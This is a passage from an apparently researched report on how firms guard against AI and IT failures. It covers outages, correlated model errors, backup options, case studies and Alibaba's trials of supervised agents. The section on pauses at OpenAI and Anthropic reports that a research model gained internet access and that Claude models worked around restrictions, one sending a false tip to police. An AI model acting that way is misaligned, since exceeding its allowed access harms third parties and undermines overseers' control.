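| Restarted machines or moved work between them | 14 | 9% |
| Rerouted requests | 7 | 4.5% |
| Deleted a faulty deployment | 1 | 0.6% |

Nearly half of the incidents ended without a repair, so a firm whose work can wait may often need no backup. But a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours from start to mitigation in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. Customers may have had only occasional errors for much of that time.

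Rerouting sends requests to another region or to another endpoint, an address at which the provider runs a model. Ranganathan and colleagues found that it was rare but shortened disruptions, whereas urgent code changes took longest because engineers had to test them. About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, so another endpoint at the same provider would probably have been working. Switching endpoints is cheaper than using a second company as a backup and avoids a change of model, but it wouldn't help if the whole provider went down. All the rerouting took place inside Microsoft, so the study doesn't test how well customers can switch between companies.

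### When two models give the same wrong answer

A second model that is running can still be wrong. To measure whether models make the same mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They excluded other questions because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right.

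Two models that both get a four-option question wrong would give the same answer a third of the time if they picked at random among the wrong options. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 such questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

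Choosing a second model from a different company helps less than a buyer might expect. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. A Google model and a model from Writer, a business AI company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

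Comparing models with a random baseline exaggerates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question asks for the price of a $100 coat after a 20% discount and offers $80, $20, $120 and $7, most people who get it wrong will pick $20 or $120. Two of them would give the same wrong answer more than a third of the time, which is the rate expected from random guessing, even if neither had learned from the other.

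Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer is. They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers when it processed them together. Answers with the same patterns compress better as a pair. They then tested the models on ten separate benchmarks.

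On the scale of shared failure, 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, about half as much. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). With meaning and ability held constant, the correlation between difference in patterns and shared failure was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12). This correlation is consistent but weak, so the measure can help a firm make a shortlist but is little use for judging any one pair.

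A firm can learn more by running both models on its own past cases and counting the errors they share. It shouldn't subtract the shared errors it would expect just because some wrong answers are tempting. If both models misread the same ambiguous refund policy, the customer gets the wrong refund, whatever the cause.

Forecasts appear to give even stronger evidence of shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 across the three pairs, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

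These figures can't support that conclusion on their own, because subtracting the same outcome from every forecast makes the errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen. The outcomes contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the guesses contribute 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

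All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. A firm that averaged their forecasts would keep most of that bias.

The models in the forecasting study and most of those on the two leaderboards are now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but if the link between accuracy and agreement still holds, they may share a larger proportion of those errors.

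### What a second checker still catches

Suppose a retailer's chatbot answers 10,000 questions, each with one right and three wrong possible answers, and gets 500 wrong. A second model with the same accuracy answers the same questions, and a person correctly settles every disagreement. An error reaches a customer only if both models give the same wrong answer.

| Second model also wrong on | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Errors that reach customers | Disagreements to settle |
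|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 500 (independent) | 33% | 8 | 967 |
| 5% | 60% | 15 | 960 |
| 50% | 60% | 150 | 600 |
| 80% | 60% | 240 | 360 |

In the third row, for example, both models are wrong on 250 questions and give the same wrong answer on 150 (60%) of them. The second model exposes the first model's other 350 errors.

How many errors get past a second model depends on how often both models fail on the same questions, as well as on the matching rate that Kim and colleagues measured. Raising the matching rate from 33% to 60% lets through only seven more errors if the models rarely fail together, but 135 more if they do so half the time. A firm should therefore measure both rates before it relies on a second model.

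In the third row, correlation cuts the share of errors caught from 98% to 70%. Catching 70% may still be worthwhile, because the person reads only 600 answers instead of 10,000, and programmers who reviewed AI code fixed 39% of silent defects. If people settle only 80% of the disagreements correctly, the share caught falls to 56%.

The fourth row is closer to the case of the lender's drifting credit model. A second model built on the same past customers would disagree with the first less often, so people would have fewer warnings of a problem.

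Asking a second model to grade the first one's work has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the answer of the grading model, or judge. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A firm that uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore underestimate the new model. It can correct for this by having people check a sample of the grades.

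In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error. But the result suggests that if a firm's model wrongly rejects good applicants, a different model would accept few of them.

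### The cost of being able to switch

A second provider may charge only for use, so fees can be low for a backup that handles few requests. Most of the cost comes from keeping it ready. After a Claude outage in June 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) wrote that a firm needs to keep testing every model it might use, because models respond differently to the same instructions. It also warned that automatic switching between providers makes systems more complex, and suggested using another company that hosts the same model.

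Even the same model can behave differently at another host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Prices were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed, maximum request length and supported interfaces varied. On average, 12.2 of the 18 hosts supported each model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 did so through an Anthropic-compatible one. A firm that builds its software around the Anthropic-compatible interface therefore has fewer backups to choose from.

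Hosts also report errors inconsistently. Some sent an empty reply or an error message with the code that normally means success. Software that switches providers when it receives an error code would miss these failures, and customers would get blank answers while the backup went unused. The firm needs to check the content of replies as well as their codes.

The switching software can introduce its own errors. Many firms reach several providers through a gateway, a program that forwards each request and keeps track of limits. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in gateways, including two that the usual monitoring doesn't detect. In one, two requests from the same conversation arrive together and one overwrites the other's record, so the model answers without part of the conversation. In the other, the gateway mixes up two instructions that an AI agent has sent to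 other software.

Other faults appear exactly when the firm needs the gateway. In a stress test, a provider briefly returned an error, and all 100 of Pandey and Singh's test agents retried at the same fixed interval. They hit the usage limit together each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Random delays between retries would have spread them out. In another case, a provider's failure left a usage counter stuck, so the gateway kept rejecting requests that were within the limit. Five examples don't show how common such faults are, and both researchers work for a company that sells gateways. A firm can look for these faults by cutting off its main provider during a quiet hour and checking the replies.

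That a backup resolves fewer chats than the main model matters less than how many wrong answers it gives. Suppose a retailer's main chatbot resolves 80% of chats and its backup resolves 70%. During an outage with 1,000 chats, the backup resolves 700. If each resolved chat is worth $5 and each wrong answer costs $40, the backup is worth using only if it gives at most 87 wrong answers. An untested backup could give more than that without the retailer noticing, and customers would have been better off with an error message.

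Whether a second provider is worth paying for depends on the cost of downtime. If engineers' time and testing cost $40,000 a year, and the second provider prevents the 78 hours of downtime in the earlier example, each hour avoided costs about $510. In the pessimistic case, where the providers share 27% of their outages, each hour costs about $630. Either price is worth paying for a retailer that loses $2,000 an hour when its chatbot is down, but not for a firm that loses $200.

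The ability to switch between hosts can also save money when nothing has failed. Li and colleagues calculate that sending requests to cheaper hosts reduced the cost of running one model by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan for about 1.5 million requests. They didn't check whether the answers were equally good, and several of them work for the company that runs the routing service. Still, a firm that splits its everyday requests between hosts gets regular evidence that both work, which it wouldn't get if one were an idle backup.

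### Choosing a backup for each kind of failure

| Backup | Outage | Silent error | Wrong action by an agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor's model | Works unless both fail together | Exposes errors the models don't share | Can review the action first, but may share the mistake | Separate instructions and tests |
| Same model at another host | Works if the hosts don't share a data centre | Repeats the model's errors | Repeats the model's mistakes | Compatibility checks |
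| Open model on the firm's own servers | Works even if every vendor is down | Exposes errors the models don't share | Can review the action first, but may share the mistake | Idle servers and staff to run them |
| Simple rules | Handle routine requests | Catch errors someone foresaw | Can block forbidden actions | Writing and updating the rules |
| People | Work if enough trained staff are available | Can check against original documents, but miss many errors | Can refuse approval beforehand | Pay and practice |

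A self-hosted model protects best against a morning like September 3, but it is expensive if it stands idle. If the servers cost $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, and the firm needs them for 88 hours of that year, each hour of use costs about $1,000. Renting servers only during an outage is cheaper, but the cloud company may have none available. The firm also has to solve problems that its vendor used to handle. About 60% of the incidents at Microsoft arose in the software that runs the models, often because requests timed out or the machines ran out of capacity, and most firms have fewer engineers than Microsoft to fix such failures.

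Self-hosting is easier to justify if the servers also do ordinary work, such as sorting incoming emails. During an outage, the firm can suspend that work and use the servers for customers. A firm that hosts its own model also controls when the model changes, so its test results don't go out of date without notice.

For simple requests, a rule-based system is a better backup than a second AI model. Thoughtworks suggests going back to ordinary keyword search when an AI search tool fails. A retailer can replace a failed chatbot with a menu for opening hours, order tracking and returns. If those topics make up 60% of chats, the menu handles most requests without another AI provider. It can't help with more complicated problems, such as a customer receiving someone else's order.

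Rules also protect against failures that a second model may repeat. A refund agent and an AI checker could both misread a complaint and approve a $5,000 refund on a $50 order. A rule that no refund may exceed the original payment would block that refund. The rule won't catch a $50 refund to a customer who was owed nothing, so the firm still needs people to check a sample of refunds.

Staff can deal with unusual cases that neither the rules nor the second model handles well, but only a limited number of them. If a chatbot handles 2,000 chats an hour and the available staff can take 50, they cover 2.5% of demand. The retailer should decide before an outage which customers reach a person first, such as those whose payment has gone wrong, and send the rest to the menu or the second provider.

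## What happened to firms when automated systems failed

Most of the evidence so far covers reviewers, trained staff or backup systems separately. The fifth link of the claim, that a firm with these protections loses less in a failure and recovers sooner, needs evidence on whole firms. Studies of many firms mostly cover failures unrelated to AI, such as late parts and storms. Reports on AI failures usually describe a single firm.

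### Slack and supply disruptions

The closest thing to a test across many firms comes from supply chains. Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009), in *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness*, studied 307 supply disruptions that listed firms announced between 1987 and 1998 to see whether slack reduces the fall in a firm's share price. In an earlier study of 519 disruptions, Hendricks and Singhal found that shareholders lost about 10% of the value of their shares over two days, after adjusting for market movements.

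Firms with more slack in their supply chains had smaller falls, as did firms with high vertical relatedness, whose businesses supply or buy from one another. Being in several lines of business made no significant difference. Firms spread over more regions had larger falls, perhaps because they were harder to coordinate, though the spread might also have helped them shift work away from the problem.

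These results support the fifth link only by analogy. Unlike spare parts, staff lose some of their ability to take over from an AI if they don't practise. Also, a share price reflects what investors expect to lose, which may differ from what the firm loses.

Baghersad and Zobel, in *Organizational Resilience to Disruption Risks*, looked at profits instead. They analysed 141 disruptions at US manufacturers, which they found in press releases from 2005 to 2013. For two years after each disruption, they compared the firm's return on assets (its profit relative to the value of what it owns) with what it would have been if the firm had kept pace with similar firms. About six people with supply-chain experience rated the severity of each disruption.

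| Kind of slack | Severe disruptions | Minor disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| More stock than the industry average | Smaller initial, maximum and total losses | Larger initial loss, perhaps larger total loss |
| Longer wait between paying suppliers and collecting from customers | Larger maximum and total losses | Smaller maximum and total losses |
| More plant and equipment relative to sales | No significant effect reported | No significant effect reported |

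The result for stock matches the earlier arithmetic, in which protection is worthwhile mainly when failures are severe. Idle plant is more like a duplicate AI system than stock is, but the study provides no evidence that it protects firms. None of the three measures counts trained staff.

Baghersad and Zobel used a lenient statistical test, accepting results that would arise by chance one time in ten. They tested 15 combinations of a strategy and a type of loss, so one or two would have passed by chance alone. Seven passed, but the three types of loss overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

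Baghersad and Zobel's method also leaves out what slack costs in normal times. If a firm earns $10 million a year on assets of $100 million and then buys another $10 million of stock as a precaution, its return falls from 10% to 9.1%. The method compares each firm's return with its own earlier return, so it would measure this firm's losses from 9.1% and miss the drop from 10%.

In data on 195 manufacturers, Lucianetti (2021), in *Surprising supply chain disruptions*, found that slack and duplicate suppliers altered the effects of major surprises in notably different ways.

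### When AI adds resilience

AI can also help a firm through a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firm Resilience*, Han, Shen and colleagues studied 3,137 listed US firms in industries such as manufacturing, mining and retail, and 141 natural disasters between 2010 and 2019, most of them storms. They measured a firm's use of AI by the share of its job advertisements that listed AI skills. They measured its exposure to a disaster by multiplying the share of its advertisements in the affected counties by the disaster's cost as a fraction of the most expensive disaster's cost.

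For a firm with all its operations in the path of the costliest disaster, share returns were about 0.55 percentage points lower during the disaster. Each percentage point of AI jobs offset about 0.24 points of that fall, so a firm with about 2.4% AI jobs would have avoided nearly all of it. The average share of AI jobs in 2019 was 0.79%, enough to offset about a third of the fall, and only 16% of firms had advertised any.

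Firms that hire AI specialists may simply be better managed. To reduce this problem, Han and colleagues also predicted each firm's AI use from the kinds of work it did in 2010–2012 and from AI hiring at other firms in its industry. With this measure, firms with more AI still got more output from their capital and staff in quarters with disasters. *Artificial intelligence and firm resilience* (2026), a separate study, finds that firms that had adopted AI before COVID-19 had higher share returns at the peak of the crisis.

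A firm that holds back on adopting AI to protect itself from AI failures may therefore become more vulnerable to other kinds of failure. The break-even calculations in the opening example left out this risk of phased adoption. The risk probably varies a great deal between firms, because Han and colleagues found no similar benefit for service firms, or for any firms during cyberattacks and industrial accidents. They suspect that job advertisements are a poor guide to where such events hit.

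Their measure also counts people who can build or run AI. A firm that rented a chatbot and hired nobody to look after it would count as having no AI, so some of the resilience may come from the staff. In one of their examples, the drug company Biogen used an algorithm to forecast that Hurricane Maria would hit Puerto Rico, where it had production. Biogen also set up a team to find the threats to its supplies, and people had to rearrange the work.

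Firms in a weaker position, such as those with little cash, stood to gain more from AI during disasters but got less additional output from each worker. Han and colleagues suspect that these firms lacked the organisation needed to use AI well. An additional worker added almost twice as much output at firms whose AI jobs required mainly managerial knowledge as at firms where they required mainly technical knowledge. This added output differed by 21% between firms with more and less demanding educational requirements, and by 3% between firms with more and fewer general IT jobs. These comparisons don't show what a firm would gain by reorganising, and Han and colleagues had no data on whether staff checked the AI or could work without it.

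### Ten Italian firms

lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025), in *Rethinking Business Continuity*, come closer to examining oversight itself. They interviewed executives, data scientists and crisis managers at ten Italian firms that used AI in crises between 2020 and 2024, and read the firms' internal documents.

When many patients arrived at once at a healthcare organisation, emergency staff changed the AI's advice on whom to treat first. Operators at an energy company overrode forecasts that had underestimated peak demand. At two other firms, managers trusted their AI dashboards during a cyberattack and a logistics crisis and stepped in late, and the firms recovered more slowly. A utility sent too few people to a flood because its AI had misjudged which areas would flood. The training data lacked recent changes in the terrain, and nobody took responsibility for the error.

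The utility and the two firms that trusted their dashboards also had rigid hierarchies or isolated technical teams. Some of their staff didn't understand the AI, and others lacked the confidence to question it. By contrast, a bank trained its continuity staff to challenge its model under stress. This contrast fits the Berkeley group's advice to let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, but the effect of checking can't be separated from the effect of a better-run organisation in these cases.

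Three firms, including the healthcare organisation and the energy company, began requiring a person to approve high-impact AI decisions. lo Conte and colleagues describe this as a response to confusion over who was responsible, so it isn't clear that the rule contributed to the good outcomes. They also didn't measure losses, costs or how often an override made things worse. Managers whose firm came through a crisis well may be more likely to remember the times they were right to doubt the AI.

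### Zillow's house-buying losses

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. At first, a pricing expert adjusted the algorithm's estimate before Zillow made an offer. Investors who sued the company alleged that it dropped the expert from initial offers in some markets in February 2021, according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. They also alleged that Zillow, having missed its purchasing targets, then raised its offers above the prices that both the algorithm and its own analysts recommended. The increase averaged 4% to 8% from about June to August, they said. The court let most of the case proceed but did not decide whether these allegations were true.

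Zillow's error was silent, because offers kept going out on time and the company would learn only months later what the homes could sell for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. The investors say part of the backlog arose because contractors began refusing renovation work when Zillow paid less for it.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 for every home it had bought (Zillow Group, 2021). Chief executive Rich Barton said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Over the year, the business that included house-buying lost $881 million before tax.

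Zillow recovered by leaving the business instead of repairing it, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had expected. It could afford the exit because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its main website business earned $545 million before tax that year. It still faces legal costs, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the investors' case will go to trial in September 2027.

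If the investors are right, people made the algorithm's prices worse by raising its offers to meet a target for buying more homes. Meaningful oversight would have required someone who could refuse to raise the offers.

Slower expansion might have limited the loss. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold that quarter, and had lost the same $31,000 on each, its write-down would have been about $95 million instead of $304 million. But if the market had stayed favourable, giving up those 6,648 purchases would have cost it about $148 million, given that it made about 5.8% per home in the previous quarter and the homes it sold in the third quarter brought in about $387,000 each. On these rough figures, the limit saves money on average only if the chance of a bad quarter is above about 41%. A firm with less cash than Zillow would have had good reason to accept the limit even if a bad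 quarter were much less likely.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from attack. Its July 2024 outage shows what can happen without a staged release, though it was not an AI failure. According to the company's preliminary review that month, CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software in stages, and customers could delay installing them. The frequent smaller updates that set which threats the software looked for went to every customer at once.

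On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike software update crashed the Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million.

Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many needed someone to delete the file by hand, and it took ten days for about 99% of them to come back online. CrowdStrike then introduced staged releases for these updates and gave customers more control over when to install them.

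If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines, the update would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The machines crashed immediately, so waiting even an hour before updating the rest would have revealed the problem. The wait would have had a small drawback, since the other 99% would have gone without protection against the newest threats for that hour.

American Airlines and United had trouble with the same update but returned to normal sooner than Delta, whose crew-scheduling software couldn't keep up with the changes. This is close to the comparison missing for AI, because the firms faced the same failure at the same time. But the airlines also differed in how many of their systems ran on Windows and where their crews were that morning, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one protection helped.

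### Replacing support staff at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, kept human support agents available but relied on them much less. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. Quality gradually fell, and in May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that this was the result of putting too much weight on cost. Klarna didn't publish an estimate of what the decline had cost it in lost customers or repeat calls.

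To recover, Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a small trial of remote workers. It kept using the AI assistant, and by November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The episode is only weak evidence that Klarna automated too much overall. Klarna may have automated about the right number of chats but made it too hard for some customers to reach a person.

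Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided in July 2025 to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system for incoming calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The system had not gone down, but the bank had misjudged how much work it would take away.

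In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and let the affected staff keep their jobs. The known consequences were overtime, extra work for managers and some embarrassment. The bank could reverse the decision at little expense because doing so took only about a month and it could turn to people who already knew the work. A year later, it might have had to hire and train new staff. A firm that is unsure whether its AI has replaced a team can keep some of that experience available by moving people to other work for a few months before it cuts their jobs.

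### Waymo's partial withdrawals

Waymo's driverless cars can ask remote staff for help. This worked for isolated problems but not when many cars had the same problem at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a surge of requests delayed the answers. Some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

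Waymo suspended its service in one city and resumed it the next day, losing about a day of rides. It then began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to request confirmation less often. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its service was smaller. A safeguard that suits a small fleet can therefore become a bottleneck as the fleet grows.

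If the remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number arriving from the usual 20 to 100, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after half an hour 1,500 cars are waiting. Even with no new requests, the last of them would wait another 30 minutes. A firm should therefore have enough backup staff for the number of requests that could arrive together, not just for an average day.

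In the next failure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway, and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was injured.

Waymo stopped its freeway trips but kept its city service, which still provided more than half a million rides a week. Because it had added freeways as a separate stage, it could withdraw from them without shutting down the rest. Some passengers who switched to ordinary cars may have faced more risk, since Waymo's own analysis found that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, that figure covers all of Waymo's driving, and the difference on freeways could be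 smaller.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories also rely on AI systems that can take wrong actions, and two laboratories recently lost time protecting against them. OpenAI restricts what its research models can reach, but in September 2026 one of these models gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. When it resumed, it kept this training off the live internet and added faster ways to stop a model and more review before release.

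The pause stopped OpenAI's most advanced work for 11 days, or about 3% of a year. The stricter requirements may cause more delay in the long run, because OpenAI says they are slowing its releases. Reuters reported in late September that, after safety tests, OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October. A later model came out in November, so the immediate delay for customers was probably a matter of weeks.

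Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the harm minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This probably makes its testing less realistic, since a model that behaves well on a copy of a website may behave differently on the real one.

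In one of these cases, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Authority to stop an AI limits the damage only after someone notices the problem. Both laboratories are also describing their own failures, and nobody has published what would have happened if they had carried on.

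### Failures that make the news

These cases aren't a representative sample. A firm has to tell its shareholders about a $304 million loss, but it has little reason to announce that staff took over when its chatbot failed. Journalists also prefer stories about companies that regret replacing people with AI to stories about companies that did so without trouble.

Counting how many of the firms with damaging failures lacked a protection can mislead. If 90 of 100 firms have no tested fallback, and every firm has the same 10% chance of a damaging failure, about nine in ten of the damaging failures will happen at firms without a fallback. The fallback makes no difference in this example, but a reader of the news might conclude that it prevents failures. To learn anything from the count, we would also need to know how many firms without a fallback had no trouble.

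Selection can also hide a real benefit of slack. Hendricks and colleagues could study only disruptions that firms announced. If a part arrives two weeks late, a manufacturer with three weeks of stock carries on and announces nothing, while one with three days of stock stops production and tells investors. The sample then includes only the second firm and misses the one where slack prevented a stoppage.

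This might also explain part of Baghersad and Zobel's odd result for minor disruptions. Firms with plenty of stock would announce a disruption only when it was bad enough to use up that stock, so disruptions that looked minor to the raters could have been worse at those firms. Researchers would need firms' internal records of every failure, including those customers never noticed, to avoid this problem.

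### The technology outages of November 2026

People can blame the wrong cause even when a failure is public. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, Chase, Workday, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages within days of each other. The aviation agency stopped every departure in the country for four hours. The outages drew attention to AI, but according to the Associated Press, the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

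Brett Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor at Vanderbilt University, reviews the organisations' explanations in Fortune's *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026). The organisations attributed the outages to a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. A researcher who counted these outages as AI failures because the firms used AI would be misclassifying ordinary faults. This mistake is easy to make because such faults are common. Goldstein cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic IT systems.

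AI may still have contributed indirectly. It is finding many more software flaws, and rushing to fix them can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for an outage at the National Security Agency in the same week. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November.

Goldstein used to let others install a fix first, in case it broke something, but now thinks waiting is too risky for firms. Within days, attackers were exploiting some of the flaws that AI had helped to find. This changes the case for phased adoption. Suppose a fix has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 million outage, and waiting a week would reveal the fault nine times in ten. Waiting would save $900 on average. But if it also added a 1-in-200 chance of a $1 million attack, it would cost $5,000 on average. The firm would do better to try the fix on a few machines for an hour and then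 install it everywhere.

One of the outages on Goldstein's list began with a disaster-recovery test, which firms need in order to find out whether their backups work. A firm can limit the risk of a test causing an outage by testing one part of its system at a time, during a quiet hour, with staff ready to switch back.

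## What review and reorganisation cost in company data

A firm bears the costs of review, practice and reorganisation mostly on days when nothing fails, which the news rarely covers. Two experiments at Alibaba, records of software developers' work and US census surveys of factories measure some of these costs. They address only the cost side of the claim's sixth link, that the gain exceeds the cost.

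### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that answered customers of Taobao, its main online marketplace, under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which covers 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly gave the agent to 302 of 647 customer-service workers for 17 days, after two weeks in which nobody had it.

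The agent took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Workers with the agent watched those chats while helping their other customers themselves. They could take over at any time, and an algorithm also alerted them to step in when a request was beyond the agent or a customer seemed upset. Workers without the agent handled every chat themselves.

For standard problems, the agent made chats about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days, 43% across all chats, rose by 2.3 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant when Wang and colleagues grouped the data by day, but it was when they grouped the data by hour, so the agent may have resolved slightly fewer problems.

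Workers took over from the agent in 65% of the chats it started. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats handled by workers without the agent.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Algorithm called a worker, request beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
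| Algorithm called a worker, customer upset | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points, could be chance | −0.52 |

(Wang and colleagues give the first saving as 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 48%. The table converts all four.)

When the agent reached its limits, a person could rescue the chat, but it then took 21% longer, which is about 97 seconds for a chat of average length. If all chats normally took equally long and every handover were of this kind, the agent would stop saving time once it handed over about 70% of its chats.

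Shorter chats don't directly reduce a firm's wage costs. Alibaba's workers handled about three chats at once, so shortening a chat by a minute saved much less than a minute of work. Alibaba also paid them for each standard chat, whether they handled it or only supervised it. The firm could save on wages only by changing the rate or hiring fewer people later.

About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked how the agent communicated. Closer supervision wouldn't help much with that unless people took over chats that the agent was resolving correctly.

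### Stepping in early

Chats with upset customers went worst. The algorithm tended to call a worker late in these chats, after the customer's frustration had built up. When workers stepped in unprompted, they did so earlier, and ratings fell less. Workers also seem to have tried less hard with upset customers. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other takeovers, and showed less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could not be saved.

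Pay may have contributed. Alibaba seems to have paid workers for standard chats by number alone, though it multiplied their pay for other chats by a quality bonus. If so, a supervisor who spent ten minutes calming a customer in a standard chat would have earned no more for it than one who ended the chat quickly.

The comparison probably overstates the harm from stepping in late, because the timing was not random. The algorithm picked out chats in which the customer was already upset, while the matched chats presumably included many calm customers. Some of the upset customers would have given a person a low rating too. Alibaba could measure the effect of timing by randomly varying the level of frustration at which the algorithm calls a worker.

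Having the agent also raised workers' ratings by 0.09 points on the 94% of chats it didn't handle, and workers finished those chats about 2% sooner. They switched to other customers less often, presumably because the agent was handling some of them. Across all chats, the gain of 0.09 on 94% outweighs the loss of 0.41 on 6%, for a net gain of about 0.06. The measured change was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

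That balance depends on the agent's small share of the work. If the gain on other chats stayed at 0.09, average ratings would start to fall once the agent took more than about 18% of chats. But the gain might grow as the agent freed more of the workers' time. A newer agent would probably also need less help from workers than this one from 2024.

A firm could instead appoint specialist supervisors, who might step in sooner. But Wang and colleagues warn that specialists could lose touch with customers' problems and become exhausted from dealing mainly with frustrated people. The trial didn't test this arrangement. It also can't show whether supervising erodes skill over time, because Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

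### When assistance disrupts good staff

Alibaba had run a larger experiment earlier that year with an AI that only advised people. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom got the assistant for four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

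On average the assistant helped a little. Chats were 1.1% shorter and ratings rose by 0.04 points, while repeat contacts didn't change. Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings:

| Agents, by earlier rating | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle | +0.08 | No clear change |
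| Fourth | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

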